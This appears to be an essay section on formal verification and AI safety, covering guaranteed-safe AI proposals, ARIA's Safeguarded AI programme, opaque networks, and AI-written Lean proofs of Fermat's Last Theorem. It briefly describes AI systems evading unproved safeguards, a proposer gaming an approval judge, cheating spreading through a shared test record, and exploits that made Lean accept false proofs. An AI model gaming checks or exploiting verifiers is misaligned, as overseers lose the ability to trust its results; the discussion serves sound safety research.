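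Language models can write some specifications. *Intent Formalization* reports that output conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. The models have improved since then, but the user still has to confirm the specifications they write. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, add in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, modelling and the choice of assumptions also become bottlenecks.

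Even a proof that code follows a published standard depends on human judgement. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes such proofs for encryption code. Reviewers don't need to read the proofs, but they have to decide whether the formal specification matches the standard, whether the proved properties are the right ones, and which assumptions to accept. The proofs don't cover leaks through the timing of operations, so the developers look for those by other means.

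Builders also tend to prove the properties they can define formally. SafeJIT focuses on proving safety partly because safety can be defined without a formal account of the whole JavaScript language. That was a sensible choice, since attackers need to break exactly this property. But a project to build general intelligence from proved components can't always choose properties that are easy to define. "Understands a conversation" would be just as hard to define even if proofs took less work.

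### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposed applying this approach to powerful AI. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The system may be an opaque neural network.

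Suppose an AI controller operates the gates of a dam. The world model covers rainfall, rivers and how fast the gates move, with a range of possibilities wherever the engineers are unsure. The specification requires the yearly chance of water coming over the top to stay below one in a million. The verifier either proves that the controller meets this bound or rejects it. But if the world model leaves out landslides, the proof may be worthless. In 1963 a mountainside fell into the reservoir behind the Vajont dam in Italy. The dam remained standing, but a wave went over the top and killed about 2,000 people.

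Tegmark and Omohundro had made a stronger claim the year before, subtitling *Provably safe systems* "The Only Path to Controllable AGI". They argue that a superintelligent system might get around any safeguard that lacks a proof, but that even such a system cannot do what is provably impossible. They want hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys set rules.

Proponents of proof argue that a sufficiently capable intelligence could find any flaw in an unproved safeguard. Such an intelligence could also look for flaws in the world model, such as an effect of heat or radio waves that the chip's designers never included, and might use them to do something that is impossible in the model. A proof protects the step from model to specification, which was already the most secure part of the design. To show that proof is the only path, its proponents would also need to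 show that every other safeguard must fail, not just that a cleverer opponent might defeat it.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model behind it. The dangers that people fear most from AI, such as engineered diseases, involve bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail, and nobody can measure the starting conditions that even a perfect model would need. He does not expect AI to improve the models in time to help with the earliest dangers. He also doubts that a proof supplied with an AI system is enough, because the buyer would have to inspect the physical machine repeatedly to know that it matches the one in the proof and continues to match it.

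Defenders of the approach reply that a guarantee doesn't require an exact prediction. Engineers can use a cautious model, which allows everything that could really happen and more, and prove that the system is safe in every case the model allows. For example, a ball rolling in a bowl with friction never gains energy, so if it starts with too little to reach the rim, it can never get out, whatever path it takes. Ammann describes certificates of this kind for systems controlled by neural networks. AI does the difficult search for a quantity that behaves like the ball's energy, and a small, trusted program checks what the AI finds.

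The defenders also allow for the model being wrong. A monitor can compare the world with the model while the system runs, and hand control to a simple backup if the two don't match. At the dam, an unexplained wave on the reservoir would trigger the backup. This helps only if the monitor detects the problem in time and a safe response exists, and the wave at Vajont would have left no time to lower the water.

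A cautious world model works well for machines with a safe state, such as a car that can stop. It is much harder to apply to an AI system that talks to people. If the model includes the possibility that any message might persuade some reader to do something terrible, only a system that sends no messages can be proved harmless. Excluding that possibility means assuming most of what the proof was supposed to establish. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest against broad claims that an AI system is safe for society, and weakest against claims about a particular machine with a few measurable dangers.

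### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024 under Dalrymple's leadership. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described a budget of £59 million and a plan to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that would use world models and proofs to identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The organisers hoped successful demonstrations would lead to agreement that powerful AI should run only behind such gatekeepers.

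In late 2025, the programme cancelled the part that was to develop machine learning for the purpose and moved £18 million of that part's funding to software tools for modelling and proof. In an interview that November, ARIA (2025) explained that it now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the abilities this research was meant to develop. Ammann, who has since become director, says the programme's aim also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

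By May 2026 ARIA had committed all its funding for tools but still had some of its funding for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027. It still aims to cover power grids, medical devices and other physical systems, and its researchers are working on a common mathematical language for models that combine software, physics, chance and neural networks. Ammann hopes this language will do for uncertain knowledge what the relational model did for databases.

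The programme's decision to start with software fits Dickson's objection, since models match reality best in software. It does not prove him right, because the programme has good reasons to move quickly on cybersecurity and its work on physical systems is still to come. Its planned division of labour matches the software verifiers' experience. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to trust only the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore building tools that help people examine these, for example by showing edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also lists as an open problem how a buyer can know that a proof is about the system actually in use, which is Dickson's question about inspection.

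## Is there still a case for understood parts now that trained networks lead?

In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody had proved that Claude was good at mathematics, or at any of the smaller skills that mathematics requires. Anthropic had trained a large neural network and measured what it could do. Developers built the other leading AI systems of 2026 in much the same way.

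A capable whole therefore doesn't need proofs about its parts. Wilson could have accepted this in 2005, since he thought brute force might well produce an AGI and objected that the result would be dangerous. The success of training doesn't show that opaque systems are safe, or that a provable route is impossible, since nobody has put comparable effort into one. But anyone who wants understood parts now has to explain what they would add to a system that works without them.

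### Was opacity avoidable?

Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts billions of numbers in small steps to reduce a network's errors, and nobody decides what any of them stands for. 1a3orn's *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) describes Yudkowsky and others as holding that researchers should therefore build AI from something easier to read. The essay argues that there is probably no better alternative, and that the opacity has little to do with deep learning in particular.

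A commenter under Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) made a similar point by asking whether the source code of a more readable AI would contain the fact that tyres are usually black. If it did, it would also have to cover the tyres that aren't, the mud that hides their colour, and everything else that people know, and it would be too long and tangled for anyone to follow. Lenat, the author of Eurisko, spent decades on such a project, Cyc, and its handwritten knowledge never produced anything like general intelligence. If the code does not mention tyres, it must describe a way of learning about them. That description might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced the language model GPT-3, a standard example of an opaque system.

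This argument shows that an AI has to learn most of what it knows, but not that it has to store its knowledge in an unreadable form. A learner might keep separate concepts, with known rules for using them. But a learner doesn't name its concepts, so this would help less than it seems to. Given a diagram of causes and effects with billions of unlabelled points, an engineer could state exactly what each arrow meant mathematically and still not know which points concerned tyres.

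Wyeth thinks a fairly short program could grow into an intelligence, but would come to look like noise as it learned and rewrote itself. One reason is that a perfectly compressed description has no visible pattern left. For example, a formula with a few dozen constants can reproduce most of a century of tide tables. If the constants still contained a pattern, someone could use it to shorten the formula further. To the extent that understanding means compressing, a system that understood the world deeply would look from outside like random digits, although the right machine could run them.

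Legg's theorem and Blum's speedup theorem support the same conclusion. Legg's theorem shows that a predictor of complex sequences must itself be complex. Another commenter explains that the faster programs in Blum's construction store answers that the slower ones have to calculate, so they gain speed from a growing table of unexplained facts.

Wyeth calls all this intuitive speculation with some mathematical support, and the mathematics concerns extremes that no real network approaches. A program that looks like noise can still be proved correct, as Hillis's evolved sorting programs show. Such a proof is possible because sorting has a clear specification, which tidy code would not provide for a mind.

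On safety, Wyeth concludes that an elegant program is not necessarily safe. A language model is trained with a simple aim, to predict the next piece of text, but the resulting network may pursue something else. Wyeth suspects that any short program that grows into an intelligence would have the same problem. One commenter replied that a well-understood design can at least block particular failures. For example, a system that keeps its probabilities within strict bounds will not give up everything for a tiny chance of an astronomical reward. But a safe system has to block all the serious failures. Another commenter pointed out that understanding a design also makes it easier to make more powerful.

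### An opaque world model with readable values

Some defenders of understood parts would accept an unreadable model of the world if they could still read the system's values. AIXI separates the two, since it receives its reward as a signal distinct from its predictions of what will happen. If a trained network turned out to have a similar separation, engineers could find the part that scores outcomes and replace it with one they had written, leaving the network's knowledge of the world unchanged.

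Language models don't seem to keep these parts separate, because the same weights handle both knowledge and decisions. The new values would also have to refer to the old world model. To make the system protect people, engineers would have to use the system's concept of a person, which might be missing or might differ from theirs in unusual cases, much as the hospital machine confused comfort with silence. Even if the values were right, a strange belief could do damage. A system whose only goal was to protect people might harm everyone it could see if it came to believe that they were simulated and that harming them would benefit real people elsewhere.

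### Pieces small enough to understand

Builders could instead start with a few small networks, each for a single task, and learn how each one works. They would then combine these into larger modules, study those, and continue until the whole was generally intelligent. When AI safety researchers discussed this plan in 2020, one compared the result to a laptop, which its makers understand because they built it from parts they understood. Training the whole system at once and studying it afterwards would be more like taking apart a laptop that had fallen from the sky.

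The main objection was that building from understood parts would be slow. People who develop modules one at a time must define each module's task before they know what the others will need, while end-to-end training adjusts every part at once to reduce the errors of the whole. A rival who trained end to end would probably finish first. Shin and colleagues' experiments suggest that assembled parts can compete when the rule for combining them is always valid, but nobody has such a rule for general intelligence.

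As a compromise, builders could train a moderately capable system end to end, identify its modules, and use them to train a more capable one. This would keep much of the speed of training, but only if people could understand the modules as fast as training produced them.

Another plan, from 2024, would have an opaque language model write the new system as ordinary code, one reviewed change at a time, and only the code would be used. The chess program Stockfish gives some reason for hope. Before it first used a neural network in 2020, it already played far better than any human, and its rating had risen by more than 700 points while its code stayed about the same length.

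A small trial on photographs was less encouraging. The planners trained one tiny network to recognise petals and another to recognise the disc at the centre of a flower, then combined them into a flower-head detector that was right about 85 per cent of the time. Their complete system for recognising one kind of flower scored 76 per cent on a test where guessing would score 50 per cent. A small network trained in the ordinary way scored 92 per cent, so the assembled system made three times as many mistakes.

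Someone also has to read the code, however readable it is. The planners estimated that a lifetime of learning might amount to ten million concepts, or 100 million lines of code at ten lines each. Someone who read a line every second without sleeping would need more than three years to finish. AI reviewers could help, but a clever programmer can disguise a deliberate fault as an innocent mistake, so the reviewers would have to catch practically every bug. Strict rules, such as a fixed limit on the length of every loop, would help by preventing some kinds of fault altogether.

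In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether general intelligence has to be a single agent. He described a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and planning, each with a bounded task. One service develops new ones, so the collection as a whole could learn to do anything, and could speed up its own growth, without any part rewriting itself. This is a version of the third premise in which the improvement happens in a development process that people can watch. That process also decides which modules to build and how to connect them, which Komponisto's thousand modules had no way to do.

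Engineers would control what goes into and out of each service, but Drexler did not expect anyone to understand how it works inside. A translation service, for example, might contain a great deal of knowledge about the world but receive and return only text. Drexler acknowledged that such measures reduce the problem of controlling AI without solving it, and that researchers still need to study when a group of services might start to behave like an agent.

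Practice in 2026 only partly matches this picture. People do give AI agents bounded tasks and combine the results, but the agents that wrote the Fermat proof all ran on one general-purpose model and specialised because they had different assignments.

### An untrusted proposer and a trusted checker

The most successful use of understood parts today requires very few of them. An opaque component proposes an answer and a certificate. A small program that people understand checks the certificate, and the system uses only the answers that pass. The proposer can be unreliable, or even adversarial, without weakening the guarantee. A proposer that is right once in a hundred attempts needs about a hundred attempts for each accepted answer, but the accepted answers are as trustworthy as if it were always right.

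Hutter's fastest algorithm already had such a checker, but the algorithm was far too slow to use because its proposer tried every string of symbols. A trained network replaces that search with good guesses. The guarantee holds even though nobody can prove that the guesses will be good.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 pieces

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a year repairing a gap that a reviewer had found. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote a version of that proof in Lean in 11 days. The Lean version has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean.

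The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. As DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) explains, the platform splits a large theorem into small ones and records which depend on which. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, each entry states one theorem. To prove it, an agent may use the theorems directly beneath it, even if they have not been proved yet, and Lean checks that the conclusion follows. At 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked every theorem above it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

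The second premise holds exactly here. Each theorem is a component, its proof is a certificate, and the composition rule is ordinary logic, so the 29,511 certificates together certify the whole. This fails if two theorems depend on each other, because then neither has a real proof. Anthropic therefore rebuilt everything as a single Lean project, which could succeed only if the final theorem depended on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. But the certified components are theorems rather than agents, so their proofs don't establish how well Claude will do at its next task.

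The agents made many mistakes. On the last day, one approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. If nobody had noticed, agents would have wasted time on a statement they could not prove, but the final theorem would have been no less certain, because Prove2Me's record marked a theorem as proved only after Lean had accepted the proof. In Vaid's teams, by contrast, cheating spread through a shared record because the automatic test accepted it.

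Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. In 24 days, dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean.

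Formalizing the proof in Lean exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, but 34 problems were more serious. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report an issue in a published argument for an important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they had to prove another way.

Proved theorems can also serve as parts for later ones. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents have formalised the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry. The result has about 16 million lines, and Axiom wants other AI agents to build on it. This resembles the 2020 plan to make larger pieces from smaller ones, except that the builders have certified the pieces without necessarily understanding them.

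The Fermat proof is harder to build on. About two in five of the theorem statements in its proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. After an update to Lean and Mathlib, 19 per cent of the proof files needed individual repair. Every line is in a precisely defined language, but Claude's own assessment was that the proof is not readable as mathematics. The plan to have AI write an intelligence in plain code could have the same problem, because people may be able to read every line and still not understand the whole.

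### How far people can trust the checker

A checker has to withstand a proposer that looks for its faults. A July release note for Lean (2026) describes a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and therefore of any statement. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who found the first bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore protects less well against a deliberate attack on both than against accidents. The September release of Lean (2026) fixed three more faults of this kind, which AI testing had found.

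Users can also trust more than the kernel without noticing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that Lean appeared to accept. The proof relies on extracting a piece of text from an impossibly distant position. By Lean's definitions the result is empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. The proof used an optional feature that trusts compiled code, which Lean lists as an extra axiom, so the kernel was not at fault.

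Claude's proof uses no such axiom, and nanoda accepted it too. The Next Web reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, also looked for cheating. He compiled the proof himself, inspected the roughly 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs, and concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely.

### Tasks with an answer to check

People must also get the theorem's statement right. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement is one line of school arithmetic, which people wrote before the agents began. Claude defined some advanced notions in restricted ways, but this could not weaken the result, because the final statement doesn't mention them. The classification needs more care because its statement has to define every family and exception on the list. If one definition were too broad, the theorem would be weaker than mathematicians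 wanted.

New results depend on the same check. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Lean played a major part in two projects on the famous Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. In October, OpenAI announced a proof by one of its models that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked that the formal version matched the real problem. They did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof.

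Most work has no such statement to check. A city cannot define in advance exactly what would make a transit plan good, and it may build a bad one before anyone knows it is bad. Drexler suggests training models to predict what people would approve of. Such a model could judge far more kinds of work than Lean can, but its approval is not a proof, and its mistakes matter more when a proposer makes many attempts. Suppose a proposer produces one good plan in a thousand, and the judge approves every good plan and 1 per cent of the bad ones. In a thousand attempts, it will approve the good plan and about ten bad ones. A proposer that learned which plans the judge approves could do even worse. Drexler warned that competition might favour systems that produce "perversely appealing" messages.

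Even in mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can check only that a conclusion follows, not whether people will understand the proof. Buzzard was already 99.9 per cent sure that Wiles's proof was correct, and he wrote that Claude's version "adds nothing" to it. His own project, which has a five-year grant of £1 million, is meant partly to produce a document that lets people explore a modern version of the proof.
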